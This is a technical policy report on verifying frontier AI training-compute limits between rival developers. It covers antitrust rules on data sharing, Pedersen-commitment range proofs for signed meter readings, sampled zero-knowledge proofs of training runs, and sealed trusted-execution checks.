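The safety zone covered health care, but companies in many industries built their data exchanges around it, as ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces Withdrawal of Information Sharing Safety Zone* explains. The Department of Justice withdrew it in February 2023 and, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements That Defined Limited Safe Harbor for Information Sharing*, called the policy statements that defined it "overly permissive." The FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, who announced the department's decision, argued that machine learning and pricing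 algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors. B could likewise still use A's utilization data three months later.

Broader US guidelines on cooperation between competitors were in effect until December 2024. They included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market (Mondaq, *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*), though leading AI developers might well have exceeded that share. Since then, the DOJ and FTC have judged each case on general principles, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines and suggested information sharing as one of the topics. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress in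 July.

AI companies can't count on an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior US official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

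The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat genuinely aggregated data as less likely to restrict competition, provided that recipients would find it hard to recover individual companies' figures. They set no fixed number of contributors and no age at which data become harmless. They are much stricter about individual companies' current and future production capacity, which A's chip count and licence budget resemble. A market with three large developers would also attract closer scrutiny than one with thirty, because each of the three could more easily work out what the others are doing.

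A law requiring the reports would reduce the risk, since the developers would be obeying an order rather than agreeing among themselves. But the law might not excuse sending B more than it required. The EU guidelines suggest giving sensitive data to an independent third party, or to a "clean team" of people who take no part in the company's commercial decisions. If B must be a keyholder, its representatives could form such a team, though they would need to have no involvement in B's own training plans while A's figures remained useful.

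## Proving in zero knowledge that metered usage is below a limit

A developer that stayed under the gate can prove to keyholders that the sum of its signed meter readings is at most the limit, T, without giving them the total. In this section, B is the developer under scrutiny, and A may be one of the five keyholders. B's two sites used 41 and 32 units in the quarter, for a total of 73, and the gate, T, is 100. B wants all five keyholders to accept that its total is at most 100 and to learn nothing else about it.

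### Adding numbers that stay hidden

The hash-based commitments described earlier won't work here, because nobody can add two hashes and get the hash of the sum. A Pedersen commitment allows this. To hide a number u, B picks a random number r and calculates

C(u, r) = g^u × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers and all results are remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, because it adds the exponents:

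C(u₁, r₁) × C(u₂, r₂) = C(u₁ + u₂, r₁ + r₂)

In a toy example, the prime is 719, g is 9, h is 4, and B's random numbers are 5 and 3.

| Hidden figure | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1, 41 units | 9^41 × 4^5 | 454 |
| Site 2, 32 units | 9^32 × 4^3 | 42 |
| Total, 73 units | 454 × 42, which equals 9^73 × 4^8 | 374 |

The keyholders see 454 and 42 and can multiply them to get 374, but they can't work out the hidden values. In this toy system exponents repeat every 359 steps, and for every total from 0 to 358, some random number would produce 374.

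B can't later claim that 374 contains a different total unless it knows which power of g equals h. With numbers this small, it could find that power by trial and error. Real systems have more than 10^75 possible exponents, and nobody knows a practical way to search them. B must not choose g and h itself, because it could pick a power of g and use the result as h. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) suggests generating such values by hashing a short public seed, so nobody has to be trusted with a secret. The keyholders would only have to agree on the seed.

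The commitment hides B's total more securely than it binds B to that total. No amount of computing power can extract the total from the commitment, but B could open the commitment to a different total if it had a quantum computer large enough to find the power that links g and h. Bünz and colleagues consider this the wrong priority for a currency, where forged money does more harm than an exposed payment. It suits B quite well, because a thief who copies the keyholders' files can never recover a total from the commitments. It is riskier for an auditor who might one day ask B to open an old commitment, since B might by then be able to give a false total.

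### Proving that the slack isn't negative

B is 27 units below the limit. The keyholders can calculate a commitment to this slack themselves by dividing the limit by the committed total:

g^100 ÷ C(73, 8) = C(27, −8)

In the toy example, 9^100 leaves a remainder of 702. Dividing 702 by 374 means finding the number that, multiplied by 374, also leaves a remainder of 702. That number is 98. B doesn't supply the 98, so it can't substitute the slack from some smaller total.

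B now has to show that the number inside 98 isn't negative. In seven binary digits, or bits, 27 is 0011011, meaning 16 + 8 + 2 + 1. The proof has three steps:

1. B makes a separate commitment to each of the seven bits.
2. It proves that each of these commitments hides either a 0 or a 1.
3. The keyholders raise each commitment to the power of its place value (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1) and multiply the results. They should get 98.

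Step 3 comes out exactly because B picks six of the random numbers freely and sets the last one so that the weighted sum is −8. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses the same technique in software that lets a trading program prove an order is within a client's limit without revealing the amount.

For step 2, let Y be one of the bit commitments. If the bit is 0, Y is h^r, and if the bit is 1, Y ÷ g is h^r. B has to prove that it knows r for one of the two without showing which. To prove that it knows r for Y alone, B would pick a random w and send a = h^w. A keyholder would reply with a random challenge e, B would return z = w + e × r, and the keyholder would check that h^z equals a × Y^e. Because w masks r, z doesn't reveal it.

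Someone who doesn't know r can fake this exchange only if they know e in advance, so that they can choose z first and work backwards to a suitable a. B uses this to run two exchanges at once, one for Y and one for Y ÷ g, splitting the keyholders' single challenge into two parts that add up to it. B can choose one part beforehand and fake that exchange, but the keyholders' challenge then determines the other part, so B must know r for one of the two. The keyholders can't tell which exchange B faked.

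The protocols in these papers weren't designed for a panel of keyholders, and responding to live challenges from all five would be inconvenient. B can easily apply the usual shortcut, which replaces the challenge with a hash of everything B has sent so far. B can't predict or steer this hash, so a single proof convinces all five keyholders. The hash must also include the statement that B is proving. An earlier version of the Bulletproofs paper described this step incorrectly, which left a critical vulnerability, and Bünz and colleagues now advise using an established software library instead of writing new code for the step.

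Suppose B had used 120 units. Its slack would be −20, which is equivalent to 339 because exponents repeat every 359 steps. Seven bits can represent numbers only up to 127, so no set of 0s and 1s would match. In a real system, −20 would become a number more than 75 digits long. B could force a match by setting the top bit to −1, since −64 + 32 + 8 + 4 = −20, but then it couldn't complete step 2 for that bit. Gopalakrishna tried a similar trick with a "bit" of 2 and also made 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof, all of which failed. These attempts test only the software. Confidence in the method itself comes from mathematical proofs.

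B must also prove that each reading is non-negative. If its sites really used 88 and 32 units, 120 in all, B could add a false third reading of −47. The hidden total would again be 73, and the proof would pass without anyone seeing the negative number. Currencies that hide payment amounts face the same danger. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* describes the remedy of proving that each amount lies in a range far smaller than the group of numbers used for the commitments.

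That 2019 survey gives overflow as the reason, since very large hidden amounts could otherwise wrap round to a small sum. B would therefore prove that each site's reading lies between 0 and 127. A correctly working meter never signs a negative reading, so this extra proof mainly guards against faulty meters and software that adjusts readings before the meter signs them.

### Tying the proof to the meters

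Nothing so far stops B from committing to 41 and 32 whatever its meters showed. The meters have to sign something, but if they signed the plain readings, the keyholders would have to see those readings to check the signatures. In the household billing scheme of Rial and Danezis, the meter signs the commitment instead. For B, each site's meter would work like this:

1. It counts the quarter's work, picks a random number and calculates the commitment.
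2. It signs the commitment together with the site's identity, the quarter and a serial number, so that B can't reuse a commitment from a quieter period.
3. It gives B the signed commitment, the reading and the random number.

B forwards only the signed commitments. The keyholders check the signatures, multiply the commitments and compute the slack commitment, so the proof can only be about the numbers that the meters signed. A household customer would then open the total so the supplier could calculate the bill, but B keeps the total secret and sends a range proof.

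This would still show the keyholders that B has two sites. A neutral auditor could hide that by checking the signatures, multiplying 454 by 42 and signing the result. The keyholders would see only 374, and the auditor would know about B's sites but not how much they were used.

The random numbers need as much protection as the readings. A keyholder who knew that site 1's random number was 5 could try every possible reading until one gave 454. Rial and Danezis warn that a supplier who also provides the meters could choose the seed for the meters' random numbers and later open every commitment. In their stronger variant, the meter signs the plain reading. The customer then makes its own commitment to the reading and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on the committed reading.

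Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for manufacturers, describes how a smart meter can save bandwidth. The meter sends encrypted readings with one signature per batch, and the customer's device rebuilds the commitments using a key it shares with the meter. *Privacy-Preserving Metering with Low Overhead*, a patent application by Danezis and Kohlweiss (2012), lists cloud computing among the resources that such a meter could measure.

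If the meter is a program rather than a circuit, keyholders also need to know that the right program produced the commitment. Gopalakrishna links the proof to an attestation from a protected part of the processor. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof's challenge includes a hash of the attestation, so B couldn't combine a genuine attestation with somebody else's proof. The scheme has so far run only with a simulated attestation authority. Even on real hardware, the attestation would show which program ran, but not that the program received correct data.

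### Size and checking time

Proving each bit separately makes for long proofs. Bulletproofs, the system that Bünz and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines all the conditions on the bits into one equation between two lists of numbers, then repeatedly folds the lists to half their length. Each fold adds only two values to the proof, so doubling the number of bits adds just 64 bytes. Gopalakrishna measured both methods on a single virtual processor core:

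| Method | Size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bit proofs, 8 bits | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
| Separate bit proofs, 64 bits | 56.5 KB | 1,450 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Bulletproofs, 8 bits | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Bulletproofs, 64 bits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.78 ms |

The speed comparison makes Bulletproofs look better than it should, because the separate proofs ran in Python, which is much slower than the Rust used for the others. The difference in size doesn't depend on the programming language. A later version, Bulletproofs+, saves another 96 bytes per proof, according to Monero (2020), a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts. That brings a 64-bit proof down to 576 bytes.

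Eight bits per number are enough for B's example in whole units. With 64 bits, the meters could count in steps of ten million FLOP and still reach the gate of 10^26 FLOP. B needs three range proofs, two for the readings and one for the slack, and Bulletproofs can merge them into one. In Gopalakrishna's tests, a merged proof for four 64-bit numbers was 800 bytes long and took 4.3 milliseconds to check. Each keyholder would run this check once a quarter.

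Hourly readings would require more computation, but still very little. Two sites would produce 4,320 readings in 90 days. Bünz and colleagues merged 512 proofs into one of 1,253 bytes, which took 12.2 seconds to make and 0.76 seconds to check on one core of a slowed-down laptop processor. Nine such batches would cover B's quarter in about 11 KB, and would take under two minutes to prove and seven seconds to check. Proof size and computing time are therefore no obstacle to proving this statement, whereas Ansari reports that proofs about the training computation itself are too inefficient at this scale.

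### Bad meters, missing chips and divided runs

A proof like this concerns only the committed numbers. If B used 120 units but a fault made its meters miss half the work, they would sign commitments to a total of 60, and B could prove without cheating that 60 is below 100. The household schemes have the same gap. Their designers rely on tamper-evident hardware rather than cryptography for correct readings (Microsoft, 2016).

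The proof also can't show that the meters covered all of B's chips. If a third site without a meter did another 47 units of work, the proof for the other two would still be valid. Keyholders can require a signed commitment from every meter on an agreed list and would notice if one were missing. But a chip that was never listed leaves no gap in the serial numbers, so keyholders need other methods to find undeclared compute.

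A limit per period is the simpler kind, because the keyholders add up everything the meters counted, regardless of how B labels it. If the quarter's total is below 100 units, no run that began and ended in that quarter can have crossed the gate. But a run that spans two quarters can cross the gate while each quarter's total stays below the limit. If B used 73 units in one quarter and 60 in the next, it could prove that it stayed below 100 each time, even if all 133 units went into one model.

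Keyholders who kept the old commitments could multiply the two quarters' commitments together and ask B to prove that the two quarters' total usage is below the limit, which B couldn't do. But a longer window also produces more false alarms about developers that run only small experiments.

A per-run limit avoids those false alarms, but B could evade it by describing a 120-unit run as three runs of 50, 40 and 30 units and proving that each is below the gate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of this, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists task splitting as a remaining risk even for limits built into the chips.

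The rule therefore has to apply to the total compute of all runs that contributed to the same model. The keyholders can easily multiply the three commitments and ask for a proof about the total of 120, but it is harder to know which commitments to multiply. The receipts described earlier, which Petrie and colleagues also propose, could help identify them, and a meter could commit to the compute in those receipts instead of revealing it.

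Commitments could also help enforce a waiting period between runs, such as the three-month delay mentioned earlier. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses commitments to hide the times at which a writer saved a document. It divides each commitment by the previous one to get a commitment to the time between the two saves, then proves that this gap is long enough. B could similarly prove that two runs were at least 90 days apart without revealing either date.

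### When no proof arrives

A developer above the limit can't produce the proof, so failing to submit one reveals that it is over. If B had used 120 units, the keyholders would learn on the reporting date that it had passed 100, but not whether it had used 101 or 180. The gate is meant to reveal this, so the leak doesn't harm developers that follow the rules. A developer with a licence would instead prove that it had stayed within its licence budget.

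A proof can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a software failure. Keyholders could allow a few days' grace, because B would still have the signed commitments and could make the proof in milliseconds once its software worked again. After that they would have to treat a missing proof as a breach, because otherwise any developer over the limit could claim a technical fault.

The same inference could reveal B's exact total if keyholders can choose the limit freely. A keyholder could ask B to prove that its total was at most 50, then, if B did not, at most 75, and so on, halving the range each time. Seven answers, counting silence as a "no", would determine any whole number of units from 0 to 100. Keyholders with different limits could also narrow the range by pooling their results. If B satisfied one keyholder's limit of 80 but not another's limit of 60, they would know that it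 had used between 61 and 80 units. All the keyholders should therefore use the same limit and fix it before the quarter begins.

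## Proving in zero knowledge that the declared training run is the one that ran

Keyholders who accept a range proof still have to trust the meters behind it. A proof about the training computation itself would reduce that dependence. In this example, A is again the developer, with its 156-unit run, and its rival B is one of five keyholders. If A could prove that its chips carried out a particular training procedure on a model of a particular size, the number of operations would follow from the procedure, and a meter that missed half the work would make no difference. A could also prove things that no meter records, such as that the run used only the declared data.

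### Why it looked impractical

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for checking large training runs, considered zero-knowledge proofs but set them aside because in practice they "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long sequences of training steps on models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues were also pessimistic in 2025, putting the overhead at about 5 × 10^5, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), in which Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang challenge this view. At that rate, A's 50,000 chips would need more than 120,000 years to prove their own 90-day run.

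The proof is difficult partly because proof systems and AI chips use different arithmetic. Proof systems, like the commitments described earlier, calculate with whole numbers and take remainders after division by a prime. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and a power of two, and they round constantly. Earlier systems therefore convert a model to fixed-point numbers before proving anything, so that 0.7314 might become 731 thousandths. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip did. The difference hardly matters for a single answer from a finished model, but in training, small differences carry over from each step to the next.

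The conversion is also slow, because one multiplication in the proof can take many ordinary multiplications on the chip. And the developer has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a case in which proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proof could run on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

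The earliest systems avoided some of this work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Later ones prove one inference or one training step in full. That review, Xia and colleagues, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give the following figures, most of which come from the systems' own makers:

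| System | What it proves | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | One training step | 10 million parameters | Under a second |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| ZKML (2024) | One inference | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
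| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model | 13 billion parameters | About four minutes |
| Attestable (2026) | Inference | 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

The last figure comes from a non-peer-reviewed company blog post, but it suggests that proofs of inference are getting much faster. Proofs of training lag behind. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. A's model has around 1.1 trillion parameters, and its run takes about 7.8 million steps at one step per second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to fold the proofs of many steps into one short proof. This saves the verifier time, but A would still have to prove every step first.

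### Committing to every step and proving a few

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that proving a whole run costs too much. In their design, A commits to every step as it happens and later proves a random sample. They assume a single auditor, and they start with *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. The sequence is:

1. A writes a training specification, a file that describes one complete training step. It lists the layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order in which machines combine their results, and the random seeds that determine the order of the data. The specification stays private.
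2. A publishes a single hash computed from the hash of the specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. The hash also covers the claims that A wants to be held to, such as a maximum of 180 units.
3. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. A trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification. This *genesis proof* ties the published hash to a program that actually runs on A's chips. A can't prepare it in advance, because it doesn't know which items the auditor will pick.
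4. At every step of the run, the chips hash six arrays of numbers in each layer, including the layer's input and output. A publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, with each step linked to the one before.
5. A network tap hashes the traffic between machines. Without this outside witness, A could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened while its chips did something else.
6. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link in the chain, which freezes the record. The auditor then reveals a secret number, committed to before training, that determines which steps, layers and entries A must prove.
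7. A reruns each chosen step from stored weights and proves that the results match the record.

If A knew the secret number earlier, it could follow the specification only at the steps it would have to prove. A panel of keyholders could extend the scheme by having each member commit to its own number and using the sum. The choice of steps would then stay unpredictable unless all five told A their numbers. But a keyholder could block the check by refusing to reveal its number, so the panel might prefer a public source of randomness, which the paper also allows.

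Alongside the record, A carries a running count of FLOP. The specification fixes how much compute a step takes, so each step proof adds that amount to the previous total and checks the result against the declared maximum:

new total = old total + FLOP of this step ≤ maximum

Each of A's steps takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so 7.8 million steps come to 156 units. Proving a sampled step doesn't verify the millions of steps that A never proves. But every step of a dense run takes the same amount of compute, so keyholders can work out the total from the compute per step and the number of steps, which the network tap counts independently.

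### Checking the arithmetic that the chip performed

A rerun can match the record only if the chips give exactly the same answer twice, and normally they don't. Rounding can make the result depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips often add numbers in whatever order is fastest at that moment, so A would have to fix the order and accept slower training.

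A then feeds the values from the rerun into a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The program here is a public checker, the same for every developer. It checks, without repeating the training, that each value belongs to a Merkle root that A published during the run and that the values fit together as the specification requires.

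More than 99% of the proving work goes into checking multiplications and additions. To check that 12 × 0.625 is 7.5, for example, the program splits each number as the chip does, into 1.5 × 2^3 and 1.25 × 2^−1. It checks that 1.5 × 1.25 is 1.875 and that the exponents add to 2, which gives 1.875 × 2^2, or 7.5. Then it checks that the chip added this to its running sum and rounded by the standard rule. The chip stores all these parts as whole numbers, so an ordinary proof system can handle them, and the proof covers the chip's own floating-point result. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 *constraints*, the small equations that make up the proof. For some other operations the program can use a lookup table, because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values.

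A single matrix multiplication in a large model can have tens of millions of entries, each the sum of more than 16,000 products. The paper's main example is Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that used about 38 units. Checking every entry in one of its training steps would require about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, which would take 1,024 chips about 174 years at the paper's assumed speed. Checking 4,605 random entries in most of the multiplications instead would take the same chips about seven hours.

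Freivalds' algorithm checks matrix multiplication faster by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of numbers and comparing the results. Here the two sides round differently, so the check would reject honest work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a version that tolerates rounding as an open problem. They think it could reduce the main part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100.

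### How much a random sample can catch

If a fraction f of the entries are wrong and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is

(1 − f)^k

With f at 1% and k at 4,605, this is about 10^−20. If only 0.1% of the entries were wrong, the same sample would miss them about 1% of the time, and reaching 10^−20 would require sampling 46,052 entries.

The same formula gives a much weaker result for steps. If A corrupts 1% of its steps and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing all the corrupted ones is about 4.3 × 10^−5, or one in 23,000. Checking more entries within each step can't improve this figure, so it is the better guide to what the proof establishes about a whole run. If A corrupts only 0.1% of its steps, it escapes detection 37% of the time. In A's run, 0.1% is about 7,800 steps, in which it could train on 23 billion tokens of undeclared text.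 The audit would catch a single altered step only about once in 7,800 attempts. The paper calls its guarantee "detection-grade", which is a fairly modest description.

A limit on compute is easier to protect, because A can't exceed it by much without changing a large part of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go through the ways of doing so:

- **Wider layers than declared.** The Merkle tree of the weights would have the wrong shape, and checking one weight in the genesis proof would expose it.
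- **More layers than declared.** The model's final output would come from a layer missing from the record, so the recorded values wouldn't fit together. The tap would also see too much traffic.
- **More data than declared.** Some steps would use items outside the committed dataset. Two random checks would catch a tenfold excess 99% of the time, and seven would catch a doubling.
- **More steps than declared.** The tap would count more exchanges between machines than the record has steps.

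If A declared a run of 100 units, just at the gate, but used extra data to reach 156, about 36% of its steps would use undeclared items. Ten random checks would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. According to the paper, checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for proving 500 to 1,000 complete steps.

This approach covers only machines behind a tap, so undeclared sites are as much of a problem as they are for range proofs. The tap also misses traffic between chips inside the same machine.

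### Estimated costs

The paper's cost estimates assume a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only the first row of the table is based mainly on measurements, and those come from a much smaller model.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on eight chips with a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimized software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
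| Total overhead for the developer | About 2–10%, or $2–10 million | Sum of the estimates |
| Proofs requested during the run | About $326,000 | Estimate for about 10,600 mostly small checks |
| Final combined proof | About 200 KB | Estimate |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast from June 2026 |

The 2–10% figure isn't directly comparable with the overhead of 5 × 10^5 that Baker and colleagues reported, because most of the saving comes from leaving most of the run unproved. Proving one full step would cost about $14,000 even with sampled entries, so proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the cost of the training. The true cost could be higher, because the estimate covers a slice of 2,048 tokens, whereas a step in a large run processes millions of tokens across many machines.

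Other assumptions may also be generous. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed proving speed, a million constraints per second per chip, may be optimistic, and that a multiplication and addition could take 50 to 150 constraints. The overhead of making results repeatable grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. It would grow further for developers who split each layer across the chips in a machine, as large runs commonly do. In the paper's tests, the settings that make this exchange of data between chips repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64–89%. The paper proposes new software to avoid this loss but has not yet shown that the software would work.

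Even at 36 months, the proof of concept would arrive in mid-2029. The paper expects purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years.

### What B would still see

A zero-knowledge proof hides its private inputs, but A also publishes a good deal of information around it. If B received the whole public record, it could learn the following:

| In the public record | What B can infer |
|---|---|
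| Declared maximum of 180 units | The scale of A's plans, before the run starts |
| Running total | A's compute so far, and 156 units at the end |
| Number of steps and the training schedule | Compute per step, and how much of the run remains |
| New Merkle roots at every step | Outages and the end of the run, almost to the second, if A publishes the roots live |
| Number of roots per step | Number of layers |

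The running total shows B the same 156 units as the bare usage report described earlier, so B can make all the same estimates. The stream of Merkle roots would reveal A's schedule in finer detail than daily totals would.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues play down the layer count and the approximate scale, because developers already disclose both under the rules that the design would serve. But those disclosures go to regulators, not to rivals. B could use the layer count to improve its estimate of the model's size. A standard dense model has roughly

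N = 12 × layers × width²

parameters, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. OpenAI's GPT-3 was 128 times as wide as it was deep. If B assumed the same proportions for the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, it would get 393 billion parameters, much closer than the 560 billion it would get from compute alone. The method isn't always this accurate. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has 80 layers, it gives 101 billion.

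A's methods are far better protected. The weights, training data, intermediate values, number formats, layer widths and the way A divides its work among machines all stay private. The random seeds in the specification, if they are long enough, also keep B from guessing the specification's contents from the published hash.

The tap is a weak point because the traffic it hashes contains the model's intermediate values. In the paper's design, the tap computes its hashes with a secret key that only A and the tap hold, so the auditor can't test guesses about the traffic against the hashes. The paper doesn't solve the problem of a compromised tap, and A would be unlikely to let B supply the tap.

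### Hiding the running total

The paper makes the running total public, but its design seems to allow the total to be hidden. The method below is an inference from how the parts of the design work.

A could replace each published total with a commitment. The proof for a step would take the old total, the step's FLOP and the random numbers in the commitments as private inputs. It would check that the old commitment contained the old total, that the new one contained the sum, and that the sum was below the limit. The checker already compares the sum with the limit, so A wouldn't need a separate range proof. The few extra hashes would be negligible beside the trillions of constraints in a full-step proof. A final proof could multiply the step count by the FLOP per step and put the result in a Pedersen commitment. Keyholders could then add that commitment to those from A's other runs and request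 an ordinary range proof for the total. The limit could be a standard budget band.

Hiding the total would only partly protect A's scale. B could still count and time the published steps. If it also knew the chip count from the licences, it could guess A's utilization and roughly estimate the total. A would therefore have to withhold the record of steps as well. It could give the roots to a neutral auditor as the run proceeded, while the keyholders received one combined root on each reporting date. The tap would also have to commit to its step count instead of publishing it.

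If A withholds the record and the checks wait for the reporting date, A must be able to reproduce any step until the auditor has chosen the sample. One copy of the weights of a 1.14-trillion-parameter model takes about 2.3 terabytes, so keeping a copy from every step would fill nearly 200 petabytes a day. It would be more realistic for A to save occasional copies and recompute the steps between them. The paper's method allows this if A also commits to everything it needs for an exact replay. The paper also describes a version that divides the run into shorter windows and finishes checking each one before A deletes anything. That version would suit an auditor better than it would suit a panel that meets once a quarter.

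### What the design can't do yet

The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the backward pass of training. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has done this for a complete language model in a chip's own floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about a million times smaller than A's. A fundamental obstacle at that size would force them to redesign the protocol.

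Matching the tap's record to A's is another hard problem. The tap records packets, whose layout depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software, while A commits to arrays of numbers. Someone would have to define a stable translation between the packets and the arrays, perhaps with Nvidia's help.

Hardware errors could also cause false accusations. The paper cites rates of about one silent error, such as a flipped bit, per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Over A's 108 million chip-hours, that would mean about 1,100 to 11,000 errors. If each error spoiled one step, an auditor who sampled 1,000 steps would have a 13% to 75% chance of hitting at least one where A's rerun wouldn't match its record. Keyholders would need to tolerate some mismatches, but a dishonest developer could then try to pass off its changes as hardware faults.

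The base design also leaves out much of what leading developers now do:

- **Sparse models.** The model itself decides which experts handle each token, so A can't declare the exact calculation in advance. It would have to commit to every such choice and prove that the model made it correctly.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A would also have to prove the attempts that the model generated and the scores they received. The paper suggests starting with tasks that a fixed rule can mark, such as mathematics and code.
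- **Several data centres.** Different parties may control the links between sites, and their separate records have to agree. A's two sites would already cause this problem if they worked on the same model.

The paper argues for starting with the pre-training of dense models, their initial training on a large body of text, because it is the simplest case and still the largest single share of training compute. But DeepSeek-V3 and many later models are sparse, so the first working version of the proof system might cover few of the runs keyholders care about.

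Results from later in 2026 don't close these gaps. In October, Liang and colleagues still called it impractical to prove every backward pass for a large language model. Their system proves only how well the finished model performs. A commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and A proves its score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Keyholders could use a proof like this to check a claim about safety tests, but not to check how much compute A had used.

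In November, Xia and colleagues called the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues a "recent blueprint" and noted that network taps at full line speed remained an open problem. They cited the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. They also pointed to the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a company picks weights that reduce a seemingly large model to a trivial calculation, yet the proof of inference still verifies. A could try something similar when accounting for 56 units as other work. It might prove that it had served a large model all month, while most of the chips it claimed to have used were training another one.

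Other recent systems avoid the overhead of generating proofs. In *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026), the developer also commits to its training as the run proceeds, but the verifiers rerun parts of the training themselves, so they need access to the model and the data.

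## Checking detailed records in sealed computers, and opening them on suspicion

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are still years away, and the first ones would not cover sparse models. Developer A and the keyholders could probably build a sealed checking system sooner. A's detailed records would enter a computer that both sides have secured, a program they have both approved would examine them, and only a short verdict would leave. The program would work on the real data, so it could rerun parts of the training on ordinary AI chips. But A's secrets would pass through a machine that A doesn't fully control, and the keyholders would have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence.

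Arms-control researchers have tried this with nuclear warheads. An inspector can identify a warhead by its radiation, but a full reading could also reveal its design. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites two systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyse the reading behind a barrier. CIVET shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Both systems use simple electronics because each side fears the other has hidden something in them. According to Cankaya, three decades of such work have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips. A computer that can rerun AI training needs far more complex chips.

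### Trusting a chip or guarding a room

One kind of sealed computer relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data from the machine's operator. A check would work like this:

1. A and the keyholders read the checking program and agree on its hash.
2. The processor loads the program and signs an attestation containing that hash.
3. A verifies the attestation and sends its records in encrypted form, so that only the approved program can read them. The keyholders can send in secret test questions the same way.
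4. The program signs its verdict and releases nothing else.

The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot was a much friendlier setting than a check between rivals would be.

Large models need many chips, and protection across several chips is recent. Nvidia first offered it on the H100. A protected program can use all eight H100s in a server, but the fast links between them carry unencrypted data. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 chips. A would need about 700 such racks to protect its entire run, but one or a few might be enough to rerun samples of it.

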